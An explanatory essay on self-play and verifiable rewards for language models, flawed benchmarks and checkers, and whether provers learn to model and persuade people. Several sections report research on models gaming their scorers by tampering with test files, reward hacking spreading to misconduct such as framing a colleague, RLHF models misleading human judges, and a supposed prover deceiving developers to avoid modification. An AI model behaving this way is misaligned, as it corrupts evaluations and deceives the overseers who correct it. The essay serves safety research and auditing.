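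Difficulty is an imperfect guide to what is worth learning. A model might correctly add very long lists of numbers a quarter of the time, and its proposer would earn high rewards for such tasks even if they taught the model nothing else. *CompassPlay* (2026) keeps Absolute Zero's coding tasks but bases the proposer's reward on how training on a task would change the solver's weights. The reward is higher the closer this change is in direction to the change that would come from training on correct solutions to 32 mathematics problems.

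The 32 problems never appear in the proposer's prompts, and the solver doesn't train on them. They still bring back a small amount of human guidance. Someone has to decide what the model should get better at, and in *CompassPlay* they do this by choosing the problems.

*Explorer-Zero* extends self-play to long tasks in software environments that change as an agent acts. Its proposer explores an environment, then writes both a task and a check of the environment's final state. The solver trains on the tasks that the system accepts, and the two take turns learning. People don't have to write the tests, but the proposer has more control than in Absolute Zero, where Python computes the answer, and it can write a faulty check.

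*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) guards against a related weakness with two separate checks. The solver reads an optimisation problem in ordinary language, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule, and writes a mathematical model of it and code to solve it. One check compares the model with a reference version, and the other runs the code for up to 60 seconds. Some failed attempts earn partial credit, including 0.1 for code that doesn't run. Scoring both the model and the code is meant to stop the solver from learning tricks that satisfy only one check.

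### How much human data is left

None of the language-model systems starts from nothing, as AlphaGo Zero did.

| System | Starting point | Source of the problems | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Random weights | Games against itself | The rules of Go |
| AlphaProof | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs | 1 million ordinary problems, translated into Lean | Lean's kernel |
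| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | A pretrained language model | Questions selected by people | Comparison with stored answers, or tests |
| Absolute Zero | A pretrained language model | The model itself | Python |
| *CompassPlay* | A pretrained language model | The model itself, steered by 32 mathematics problems | Python |

Absolute Zero's claim to use no data refers only to the self-play stage. Its best 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.2% before that stage and 50.4% after it. The model had learned to write working programs, read English prompts and reason in sentences during pretraining. AlphaProof, too, had learned to imitate human proofs before its self-training began.

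AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that a system can reach superhuman skill with no human examples, but only for a game with simple, complete rules. Absolute Zero started with a model that had already learned from human data, so it is evidence that such a model can keep improving without new problems from people.

### Trivial tasks and stalled gains

Self-play can continue long after the model has stopped learning much from it. In one version of Absolute Zero, the proposer had to build new programs out of old ones, so that tasks would get steadily harder. It often wrote a program that just returned the old program's result, which made the task look more complex without making it more difficult.

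Other tasks revealed their answers through variables defined outside the main function. Zhao and colleagues removed these variables automatically, but performance on the self-play tasks got worse. Removing comments from the programs also reduced performance, possibly because some comments contained hints that made otherwise impossible tasks solvable, so they kept both the variables and the comments. The proposer should get no reward for a task made trivial by a leaked answer, but the task still enters the store from which the system draws later examples.

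Variety is also hard to maintain. Extra rewards for complex or diverse programs made no significant difference, and showing the proposer mainly recent tasks risked collapse. Starting from human-written programming problems gave the model an early lead in coding, but it levelled off at about the same score as without them and did worse in mathematics. After about 200 steps, the 3-billion-parameter model stopped improving on tasks like those it had practised, while the larger models continued to improve.

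Developers can watch for these failures by reading samples of the tasks and testing the solver on problems the proposer didn't generate. The proposer's reward is a poor warning sign because it depends only on how often the current solver succeeds.

### New ability or existing ability

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches language models anything new or only makes them better at using what they learned in pretraining. It is hard to tell which is happening from ordinary test scores. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts before RLVR, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. Training that raises the 2% to 60% is very useful, but the model could already find the solution.

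Several results suggest that training mostly draws out skills the model already has. Zhao and colleagues cite a study in which RLVR with one human example almost matched training with thousands. One problem can't teach much mathematics, so most of that gain probably came from knowledge the model already had. Absolute Zero's gains also depend heavily on the starting model, as one would expect if the ability came from pretraining.

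AlphaGo Zero is the clearest evidence that self-play can teach new skills, because it started from random weights and had no existing skill to draw out. It is less certain that the same holds for language models, but AlphaProof provides a relevant test. After training, it solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each. Earlier versions of the network couldn't reach that level even with vastly more search. They had the same pretraining, so AlphaProof appears to have learned something that more search alone would not have found.

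Absolute Zero's scores don't show how many of the newly solved problems the untrained coding model could have solved with more attempts. Zhao and colleagues took only one answer from each model, which it generated by always choosing the likeliest next word.

### Why a strong opponent is not an overseer

The 2018 debate proposal used AlphaZero as an example. However, a self-play opponent mainly provides harder practice, while a debater helps the judge reject a false claim.

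In Go, an opponent can refute the claim that Black wins from a certain position by playing White and winning. If White loses, the rules establish only that White lost this game, which better play might have won. Two copies of the same network, like two debaters, may also share a blind spot. These limits do little harm if the developer wants a strong player, but they matter to someone who wants to know whether the claim is true.

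The players in Absolute Zero also compete. Ignoring penalties, when the solver sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, its average reward is s and the proposer's is 1 − s, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. But they compete over how hard the task is. The correct answer has already been computed by running the program in Python, and the proposer can't challenge the solver's answer. If an unreliable program gets past the checks and its recorded output is wrong, neither player is rewarded for pointing that out.

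AlphaProof comes closer to oversight because it uses some of its attempts to search for disproofs, and a disproof that Lean accepts shows that the statement is false. Training and oversight still have different requirements, because a mistranslated theorem is adequate for training, but the person who asked the original question learns nothing from a proof of it.

This difference affects users after training. The best 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model correctly answered 72.6% of 500 mathematics problems. A user with a new problem has no answer key, and the model provides neither a proof nor an opponent with an incentive to find mistakes. Users can still check AlphaProof's answers because each comes with a Lean proof.

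Zhao and colleagues present verifiable rewards as an alternative to having a weaker teacher supervise a stronger model, and suggest they may be more reliable. This is a good argument for outcomes that a program can score, because Python scores an answer the same way however capable the solver becomes. A developer still needs another judge to supervise anything else about the model, including the reasoning behind a correct answer.

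## When the machine judge checks the wrong thing

A machine judge, such as a Python interpreter, checks only what its specification covers, whether that is a formal statement, a test suite or an answer key. It can't check anything the writer meant but left out. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the term reward hacking for behaviour that earns a high score while bypassing or damaging the goal the score was meant to represent. A model can learn this behaviour without intending to deceive, if training rewards it.

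### Formal statements with the wrong meaning

In Lean, dividing a real number by zero gives zero. This convention is convenient and harmless to people who know about it. But it means the kernel correctly accepts a proof, using x = 0, that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0, which is false in ordinary mathematics. Similarly, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. If a translator represents a bank balance as a natural number, a prover can give a proof, which the kernel also correctly accepts, that no withdrawal makes the balance negative, although real customers can still go overdrawn.

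A bad translation can also turn a true claim into a false one. For integers, a − b + b always equals a, but for Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5 because 3 − 5 is 0. This error wastes the prover's time, but it is less dangerous because the judge doesn't accept anything false.

The kernel never receives the original claim, so it can't measure how often translations are wrong. Someone has to compare the two versions, which is slow. Even at a 1% error rate, about 800,000 of the roughly 80 million statements AlphaProof trained on would be mistranslated.

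### Specifications that are too easy to satisfy

Even a faithful formal statement may be trivial to prove because its assumptions contradict each other. For example, "Every whole number above 5 and below 3 is prime" is true because there are no such numbers. The contradiction is easy to see in a sentence this short, but in a long formal development the conflicting assumptions may sit in separate definitions, and a prover can derive any conclusion from them.

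Program specifications more often leave out a requirement. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists, but the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

Two easy checks catch many of these errors. An assessor can ask for one example that satisfies all the assumptions, and can test whether the specification rejects some deliberately bad programs. A specification that passes both checks may still be incomplete, because the assessor may not have thought of the kind of bad program it wrongly accepts.

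### Faulty tests and answer keys

Most machine judges for software use tests, and tests cover only some of a program's behaviour. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of coding ability, takes its tasks from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the unrepaired code. Its own repair has to pass all the tests, which it doesn't see.

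OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and keeping 500. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4%:

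- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular implementation details. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One came from a repair that fixed three problems, but the description covered only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the reviewers chose tasks that a model often failed. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%. If no honest solver could pass those 82, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

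Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. In one, its reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software, which named a parameter that the tests required. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions from memory, so a high score partly measured what a model had seen in training.

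These flaws mainly affect completeness, since the tests reject correct work. The opposite error, accepting incorrect work, is more dangerous for an overseer, but it is hard to find in a sample of tasks that models failed. Models will usually pass tests lenient enough to accept incomplete repairs, so those tasks won't appear in the sample.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken. A separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has retracted its recommendation.

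This time the reviewers did find lenient tests. The engineers judged them to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with only 4.1% in the agent review. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the best model was failing fewer than 20% of the tasks. If at least 27.4% of the tasks are broken, that model must be passing some broken ones.

Answer keys have errors too. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, had mathematicians review every problem. Epoch AI reported that second reviews of a random sample then found errors in about one in 20. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. An update in June, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, corrected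 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

| Benchmark | What reviewers examined | Number with faults | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that a model often failed | About 82 | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 tasks that a filter flagged | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 problems | 147 | 42% |

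The rates aren't directly comparable, because the reviewers chose tasks differently and counted different faults. But specialists had checked both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath before release, and Epoch AI had once described SWE-bench Verified's error rate as relatively low. An assessor shouldn't accept a developer's early estimate of such a rate without checking it.

### Faults in the checker itself

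Even if the specification is perfect, the program that enforces it can have a bug. In a proof checker, one bug can make every verdict worthless, because once the kernel accepts a proof of a contradiction, a prover can derive any statement from it. A mistranslated theorem, by contrast, usually affects only that theorem and whatever builds on it. A second, independently written checker guards against bugs in the first.

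Test suites depend on much more software. Some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail just because the operating system or Python version was different. FrontierMath's scorer allows each submitted answer 30 seconds to run, so a slow but correct answer may pass on one computer and fail on a slower one. Running a check several times on different machines exposes unstable verdicts, but not a bug that gives the same wrong verdict every time.

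A capable prover may also investigate the checker. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a security test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked. The builder should therefore run the checker where the prover can't read or change it.

### What a model learns from a flawed scorer

A judging flaw that makes a benchmark a few points less accurate can do more harm in training, because training reinforces whatever behavior earns the reward. UK AISI notes in its work on debate that getting a model to explore more strategies doesn't necessarily help if the reward function is bad.

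Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small task to measure this. A model has to combine some numbers to reach a target, as in 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. It can either solve the puzzle or tamper with the files that define and check it. Training uses only the result of the supplied test, R_proxy. A separate program, which the model can't affect, checks the original puzzle and gives R_true. An attempt counts as reward hacking when

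R_proxy = 1 and R_true = 0.

Of eight models trained directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle despite the loophole. Khalifa and colleagues then added a common preparatory step, training the models to imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. All of these solutions had passed the supplied test, but about 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, passed because o4-mini had cheated.

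This was enough to change what several models learned later. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated when trained directly, ended up cheating in 96% of attempts, and some models abandoned correct methods they had been using. Others were less affected, and Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) hardly cheated at all. In three smaller models, a larger share of bad examples made cheating start earlier, even with the same total number of examples.

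The cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that exploited those tests rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for a coding model of the same size. Because the cheating took a different form, Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit rewards. A language model labeled the cheating solutions, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial (κ from 0.60 to 0.81), so the percentages are approximate.

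They also compared four remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All of them kept cheating below 20%, but they affected honest performance very differently.

| Remedy | Puzzles solved honestly | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Remove cheating examples before training | About 78%, the best result | One reliable check of every example |
| Reduce the reward for detected cheating | Recovers and keeps improving | A tampering detector throughout training |
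| Forbid cheating in the prompt | Near 40% with mild wording, zero with strict wording | A prompt |
| Inoculation prompting | Falls early, then partly recovers | A prompt during training, removed afterwards |

In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the scorer is acceptable, or ask it to do so. They hope the model will associate the behaviour with that instruction and stop when the instruction is removed.

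### Whether cheating spreads to other misconduct

A model that learns to game a test may also become untrustworthy elsewhere. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes evidence of this from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic's own training environments in 2025. Models that learned to exploit coding tasks in those environments also cooperated with malicious users and tried to undermine oversight. Inoculation prompting largely prevented the exploits from leading to this other misbehavior.

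Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave it hints about the loopholes. They scored its behaviour from 0 to 1 on ten measures. In one of the scenarios used for scoring, the model works as a trading assistant and can expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules.

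Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, with average misalignment scores from 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs. Training on repaired tasks kept the scores low, and so did inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny also tried training the model beforehand on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this made the misalignment worse. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, yet scored from 0.37 to 0.55 once it learned to cheat. So asking a model what it believes isn't enough to find out how it will generalise.

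Results from other open models are less consistent. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe tests at the UK's AI Security Institute on four models from two families. With hints in the prompt, all four learned to cheat under most settings, but the amount of other misconduct varied. In the runs with hints that the paper highlights as most misaligned, the overall misalignment rate was only 4.0% to 6.4%. In another setting, one model framed the colleague in 65% of trials. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

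Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements. Golechha and colleagues had to correct the evaluations they inherited, which sometimes counted gibberish or confusion as misconduct. Both teams also used language models to grade behaviour, so faulty judging could affect their own results. Both made cheating easy to learn, so the results show that cheating can spread once a model has learned it, but provide little evidence of how often normal training teaches it.

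Researchers at Anthropic also note that it is hard to tell in advance which inoculation prompts will work, and that longer training sometimes weakens their effect. If a developer can find the fault in the task, fixing it is safer than inoculation prompting.

### Remedies and their costs

Having two teams write the specification independently can reveal some errors. If both versions are formal, a prover can try to show that they are equivalent, and a proof checker can verify the result. If each team is wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1%. The method doubles the work of writing specifications, and it fails when both teams misunderstand the request in the same way.

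Held-out tests take less work. The developer trains the prover against some tests and keeps others for checking. Khalifa and colleagues did this with their programming problems, showing the models at most three tests for each. A solution that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may contain an ordinary bug rather than a cheat. Hidden tests can also be flawed. In SWE-bench Verified, solutions failed them for not meeting requirements that nobody had stated, and the tests stopped being a fair check once models had learned the repairs from public code.

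A developer can also reward an opponent for finding gaps. For its *MiMo-V2.6* models, the Chinese company Xiaomi assigned an agent to look for leaked solutions and other weaknesses in the training tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that developers repaired what the agent found and reran it until it could find no successful exploit in any task. This test is useful, but a more capable agent might still find an exploit. As with objections to a formal statement, someone has to decide whether an alleged gap is real. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the agents reported lenient tests less than half as often as the engineers did, which is a reason for caution here.

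The remaining option is for people to check specifications while machines check the work. In discussing debate, Irving has suggested something similar, in which people check specifications for questions they can judge reliably, and programs or proofs use those specifications to handle more of the next, harder stage. One specification can serve for thousands of attempts, so people do much less work than if they graded every answer.

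Reviewing a specification still takes a lot of effort. The 2024 review of SWE-bench took about 5,100 individual assessments, and at least 82 flawed tasks remained afterward. Reviewers also need different skills, because they have to imagine unwanted solutions that would pass as well as check that the intended one does.

### How far specifications can reach

Dalrymple and colleagues made the most ambitious case for formal specifications in 2024, when they proposed a programme called "guaranteed safe AI". Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

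Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. The world model describes how insulin changes a patient's blood sugar, and the specification sets a minimum level. A proof could cover every dose the system might give in every situation the model describes, including situations too rare to appear in any trial. Supporters value this because tests of a powerful system may miss the one case that causes a disaster. The specification also needs only to rule out the harms in question, not to capture everything people care about.

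Critics object that the certificate is only as reliable as the world model. If the model leaves out the effect of exercise, the patient may still collapse even though the proof is valid. A developer can allow for a wide range of patients and activities, or settle for a bound on the probability of harm. But each allowance makes the proof harder, and the developer can't allow for an assumption that nobody noticed. The problem is worse for a question such as whether a new policy would benefit a country, because the model would have to cover how millions of people respond, including to the AI system itself.

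A critic raised a similar objection to Irving's more modest proposal, arguing that people cannot quickly become confident in a formal account of a philosophical question. The critic pointed to theories of rational decision-making that looked right until somebody found cases where they failed. Irving replied that an imperfect theory can still be useful if people know its limits. Newton's physics is wrong at very high speeds, but engineers know the range in which it has worked. A debate could establish that a question falls outside the tested range of a specification, and the system would then decline to answer.

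That would leave some questions unanswered even when the AI system knows a better theory. Irving accepts this, provided that developers aren't put at too great a disadvantage by such gaps. If rival systems gain a decisive advantage by acting on the better theory, a developer who stays within the tested range may not be able to compete.

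## Whether provers still learn to model and persuade people

A developer might accept some gaps in a specification if using one kept the prover from learning how to persuade people, which could be a worse danger. When a person is the judge, every reward carries some information about what convinces people, and the prover can learn from it. A machine judge can remove this source of information, but the prover may still learn about people from its training text and its later users.

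### The case against human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) distinguishes what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to evaluate it, such as approving whatever looks good after a short inspection. Human models, as the paper uses the term, capture these procedures. A system that fits the procedures too closely may produce work that people approve of but would not want if they understood it.

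Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network, and the system's developers inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system knows a lot about transport and nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If the system also models the developers, the design may look good partly for that reason. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a high mark is weaker evidence of knowledge if the student studied past papers instead of the subject.

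A commenter on the post used a calculation to show why it matters whether safety measures fail independently. Suppose a developer has three measures, each with a 60% chance of stopping an accident, and only one has to work. The chance of stopping the accident is 94% if they fail independently, but only 60% if they always fail together. A human audit likewise adds little protection if the system has already learned to satisfy the same human judgment.

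Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. They argue that a small change in design could turn a system that models people accurately into one that uses those models to manipulate them, for instance by predicting which loopholes its overseers would miss. A mistake in a goal that refers to people may also do more harm than a mistake in a goal about puzzles. OpenAI has described a mild accident of this kind, in which a bug reversed the sign of a language model's reward. The model still wrote fluent text, but it learned to produce only the sexually explicit material that raters were told to score lowest.

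Two years later, in a conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Garrabrant gave a reason he now considered stronger. An overseer who can inspect a system's internal workings might notice if a physics system started modeling people. If the system's job requires it to model people, the overseer has to distinguish honest communication from manipulation, which is much harder.

The 2019 post lists debate and amplification among the methods that have human modelling built in, but adds that some of their technical results might still apply if an algorithm gave the feedback instead of a human, as a machine judge does.

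### What critics replied

Shah's main objection is that avoiding human models also means giving up human oversight of a system's reasoning. Feedback on results, such as whether a transistor works, may contain little information about people, but feedback on how the system reached those results usually reflects how people think, and the system will learn from that. Without such feedback, Shah said, debate is just a two-player game like AlphaZero's. He expects good oversight of reasoning to reduce the risk of manipulation more than the system's added knowledge of people increases it. Garrabrant is much more pessimistic about such oversight, and this seems to be their main disagreement.

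Formal proofs are a partial exception to Shah's objection, because Lean's rules for checking each step contain nothing about human psychology. However, Lean doesn't check the private reasoning the prover used to find the proof.

Shah also argues that a system has to know a lot about what people want to be very useful. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that this is a serious difficulty, since even the transit network is for people. Shah also doubts that keeping a system ignorant of people would protect anyone for long. A far more capable physics system with goals of its own might study the outside world to get more resources and quickly learn about the people in it.

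Another commenter rejected the claim that modelling people is close to manipulating them. If a police data scientist trained a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, the commenter argued, nobody would cancel the project for being "close" to a model that plans the perfect crime. The example answers the original claim well but Garrabrant's later version less well, because nobody can yet read a large neural network the way an overseer can read a simple statistical formula.

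Shah thinks that whether a system learns to model people depends more on its task than on the source of its feedback, so using debate or amplification doesn't necessarily conflict with avoiding human models. A system trained through amplification to do physics would mostly learn physics, while a system trained for sales or marketing would learn about people regardless of who judged it.

In the comments, a critic tested this on the automated tasks that Christiano and colleagues used for amplification, such as repeated permutations. The critic asked whether the system would gain any incentive to manipulate a person who replaced the program and gave exactly the same feedback. Garrabrant agreed that in practice it would not. He thought the danger came from training a system to predict people across a wide range of questions, because predicting people and manipulating them take similar skills.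 The danger therefore depends on how much the verdicts depend on human psychology, and a machine's verdicts may depend on it too.

### What the reward teaches

A prover gains nothing from predicting people's reactions if Lean or the rules of Go decide its reward, but it may gain a lot if the judge is a verifier trained on human ratings. Using an off-the-shelf language model as the judge doesn't necessarily remove this incentive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does, and notes that it inherits many of the concerns about human feedback.

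*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on how such rewards affect people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to predict human preferences, then trains a language model to earn high scores from it. Wen and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 programming students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

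Training made people approve the outputs more often, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. The last two columns below show how often people accepted wrong outputs on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
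| Questions, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the reading questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. On the programming tasks, they wrote code that was harder to read, so people had to rely on their own tests.

The programming result matters most for machine judges because its reward came from a fixed program. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts. In one case, a wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Training with a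 rule-based judge can therefore teach a prover to fool people if the judge misses the same errors they do.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself, using the right answers for the reading questions and the full test suites for programming. People judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions. The models became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. Their acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than under the other rewards. On the reading questions, the explanations were often unconvincing, and people tended to choose "unsure".

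This comparison supports using verifiable rewards, but it covers only two tasks and small models. As *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes, verifiable rewards also don't suit tasks whose answers are hard to check.

Later work casts doubt on the question-answering results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report major bugs in the experimental code. The code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to find the right answer. A model without that information can still learn to argue better, but not to answer correctly.

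Chandna and colleagues reran only the version based on general chat preferences. When they used a newer model and made some small fixes, it no longer learned to exploit the reward. When they also corrected the main bugs, training appeared to make the answers much more accurate. Their test doesn't show what would happen in programming, and they say they do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead.

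The percentages for reading questions are therefore poor evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. The bug is still informative, because the incentive to persuade is probably strongest when a model can't find the truth but can still earn a reward for seeming right. A judge that scores only correctness does not reward such a model for making a better argument.

Even without a human judge, the prover's writing may affect people. Kirchner and colleagues trained sneaky provers against a small verifier, and these provers may have become harder for people to catch, although no person's verdict affected the reward. A prover that learns how its scorer works may also learn something about the programmers who wrote the scorer.

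### What the training data teaches

A language model learns a great deal about people from human text before a machine judge first scores its work. That text includes arguments, advertisements, lies, apologies and advice on how to persuade. Training on proofs or test results isn't designed to remove this knowledge. In Absolute Zero, a model wrote about outsmarting people even though Python was its only judge.

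In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This is evidence that current systems can use what they know about people to persuade them, but it doesn't show that a prover would try to persuade anyone when its reward comes from a proof checker.

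To keep a prover from learning to model and persuade people, a developer would have to control its training data. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from its own games, had almost no opportunity to learn about people. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training systems in program-generated environments instead of on human text and video. Shah expects this to be much harder than letting a system learn from people how to reason.

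Leaving out ordinary human text may not be enough either. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them. The mathematical text and code that AlphaProof was trained on contain much more, including variable names, comments and habits of explanation. This information is still much less useful for manipulating someone than a large collection of personal conversations.

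### What later use teaches

People may give a trained system information that its judge never gave it. A user who asks for help with a proof may reveal which steps seem obvious to them, which authorities they trust and when they are likely to give up checking. A language model can use these clues within the same conversation, without any change to its weights.

Developers may also train the model again. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training language models, has separate stages for reasoning and coding, but its released model comes out of a final RLHF stage. That stage rewards concise, helpful and harmless responses, using prompts from a public preference dataset and scores from an existing reward model. The developers bought no new human labels, but this stage still optimises a learned score for response quality. An assessor therefore has to test the released model, since an earlier version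 may have been trained under different incentives.

People also influence a system by choosing which version to keep. If developers reject each design that looks wrong, change the system and try again, they favour versions whose mistakes they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and note that it happens even if no system models people. They consider it less worrying than rewarding approval during training, because selection happens much less often.

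A developer can limit what a prover learns from later use by restricting what it exchanges with users. A service could return only a formal proof and the result of Lean's check, with no conversation and no training on users' reactions. This would protect users from persuasive explanations, but they would have to understand the formal statement without the prover's help.

### A missing incentive and a missing ability

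A machine judge can remove only one of these three sources of a prover's model of people, the reward, and only if the judge's verdicts neither predict human approval nor copy human blind spots. Removing that reward takes away an incentive to persuade people, but a language model may already have learned how to persuade them from its training data.

AlphaGo Zero had neither the ability to model and persuade people nor an incentive to do so. A pretrained language model that learns to write Lean proofs has the ability but gets no reward for using it on people. If the same model is later trained on users' approval, it has both. The incentive can therefore return quickly, and the model doesn't have to learn about people from scratch.

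The incentive may also come from a goal that the developer didn't intend. Suppose a prover has the goal of avoiding modification by its developers. The proof checker gives it no reason to deceive them, but a conversation about its behaviour might. The developers could then learn little from a perfect record with the checker about whether the prover was honest in the conversation.

Even so, replacing human approval with an exact judge helps, because training no longer rewards the prover for persuading people. A prover trained for human approval may get better at persuasion with each training step, whether or not it has a hidden goal, while the same amount of training with an exact judge makes it better at finding proofs. The developer still has to worry about what the model could do to people.

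### Tests before and after training

An assessor can measure ability and tendency separately. The following procedure combines parts of Wen and colleagues' design with some additional controls:

1. Save the model before training with the machine judge, and again afterwards. If possible, train a third copy from the same starting point on human approval.
2. To measure ability, instruct each version to argue for assigned true and false claims. Record how far people's beliefs move, and compare this with what happens when they read a plain statement of the claim.
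3. To measure tendency, give each version ordinary questions with known answers and no instruction to persuade. Record how often people accept its wrong answers.
4. Include questions that the model can't answer from the material it has. Check whether it admits this, invents evidence or hides the gap.
5. Hide from the evaluators which version wrote each answer, and let each person see a question only once.

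If a prover was good at modeling and persuading people before training and remains so afterward, the ability probably came from the data, and the machine judge hasn't failed. If people accept more wrong answers after training, the judge may have rewarded something that also fools people, as the two simple tests did. Comparing questions that the prover gets wrong both before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did, helps to separate this effect from a change in accuracy.

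Detecting small changes takes many judgments. If people accept 40% of one version's wrong answers and 50% of another's, a study needs about 390 independent judgments per version for an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It needs more if a few evaluators supply most of the judgments.

Automatic deception detectors may not be an easy substitute. Wen and colleagues tested a method that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on their own programming model, which had learned to mislead without being deliberately trained to. An assessor should therefore test a detector on behaviour that arose during ordinary training.

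Human audits can provide further evidence if developers don't use the results as rewards, to choose among versions, or to fix prompts. Versions selected or changed in response to an audit are no longer independent of it. For example, if developers submit ten flawed versions and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass about 40% of the time.

One solution is for developers to use one audit team's findings to repair the system and keep another team and its questions for a final test. If the system fails that test, they need new questions, and preferably new auditors, for the next attempt. They should also report how many versions they submitted.

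The auditors need practice on systems with known faults. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier exercise in which four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues released a similar model so that others can test their auditing methods. Such an exercise measures whether auditors can find a known problem, which is useful to establish before relying on their failure to find one in a new prover.
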